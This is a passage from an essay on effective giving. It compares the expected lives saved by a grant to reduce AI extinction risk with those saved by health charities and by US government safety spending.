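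This is a strong objection for a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive. Saving 8,200 lives through health charities costs $41 million, so she should choose the AI grant only if it costs less than that. At Kosonen's price of $100 million, the charities would save 20,000 people instead. But Kosonen assumed a total risk of 0.1%. If the risk is 5% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the grant costs $2 million and saves about twenty times as many expected lives as the charities would for the same money. Hazem adds that a short timeline reduces what the charities achieve, because a two-year-old saved today gains little if everyone dies two years later. He lowers the value of a donation to the charities by about a quarter to allow for this and for the chance that AI will soon end poverty anyway.

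The comparison with health charities matters less for the US government when it spends on behalf of its own citizens, since it already pays up to $13.7 million per life saved for safety measures. The one-in-a-million grant would cost about $290,000 per expected American life saved if the total were $100 million, and about $6,000 if it were $2 million. If the government refused the grant because one in a million is too small a difference, it would reject a much cheaper way to protect its citizens than many it already uses.
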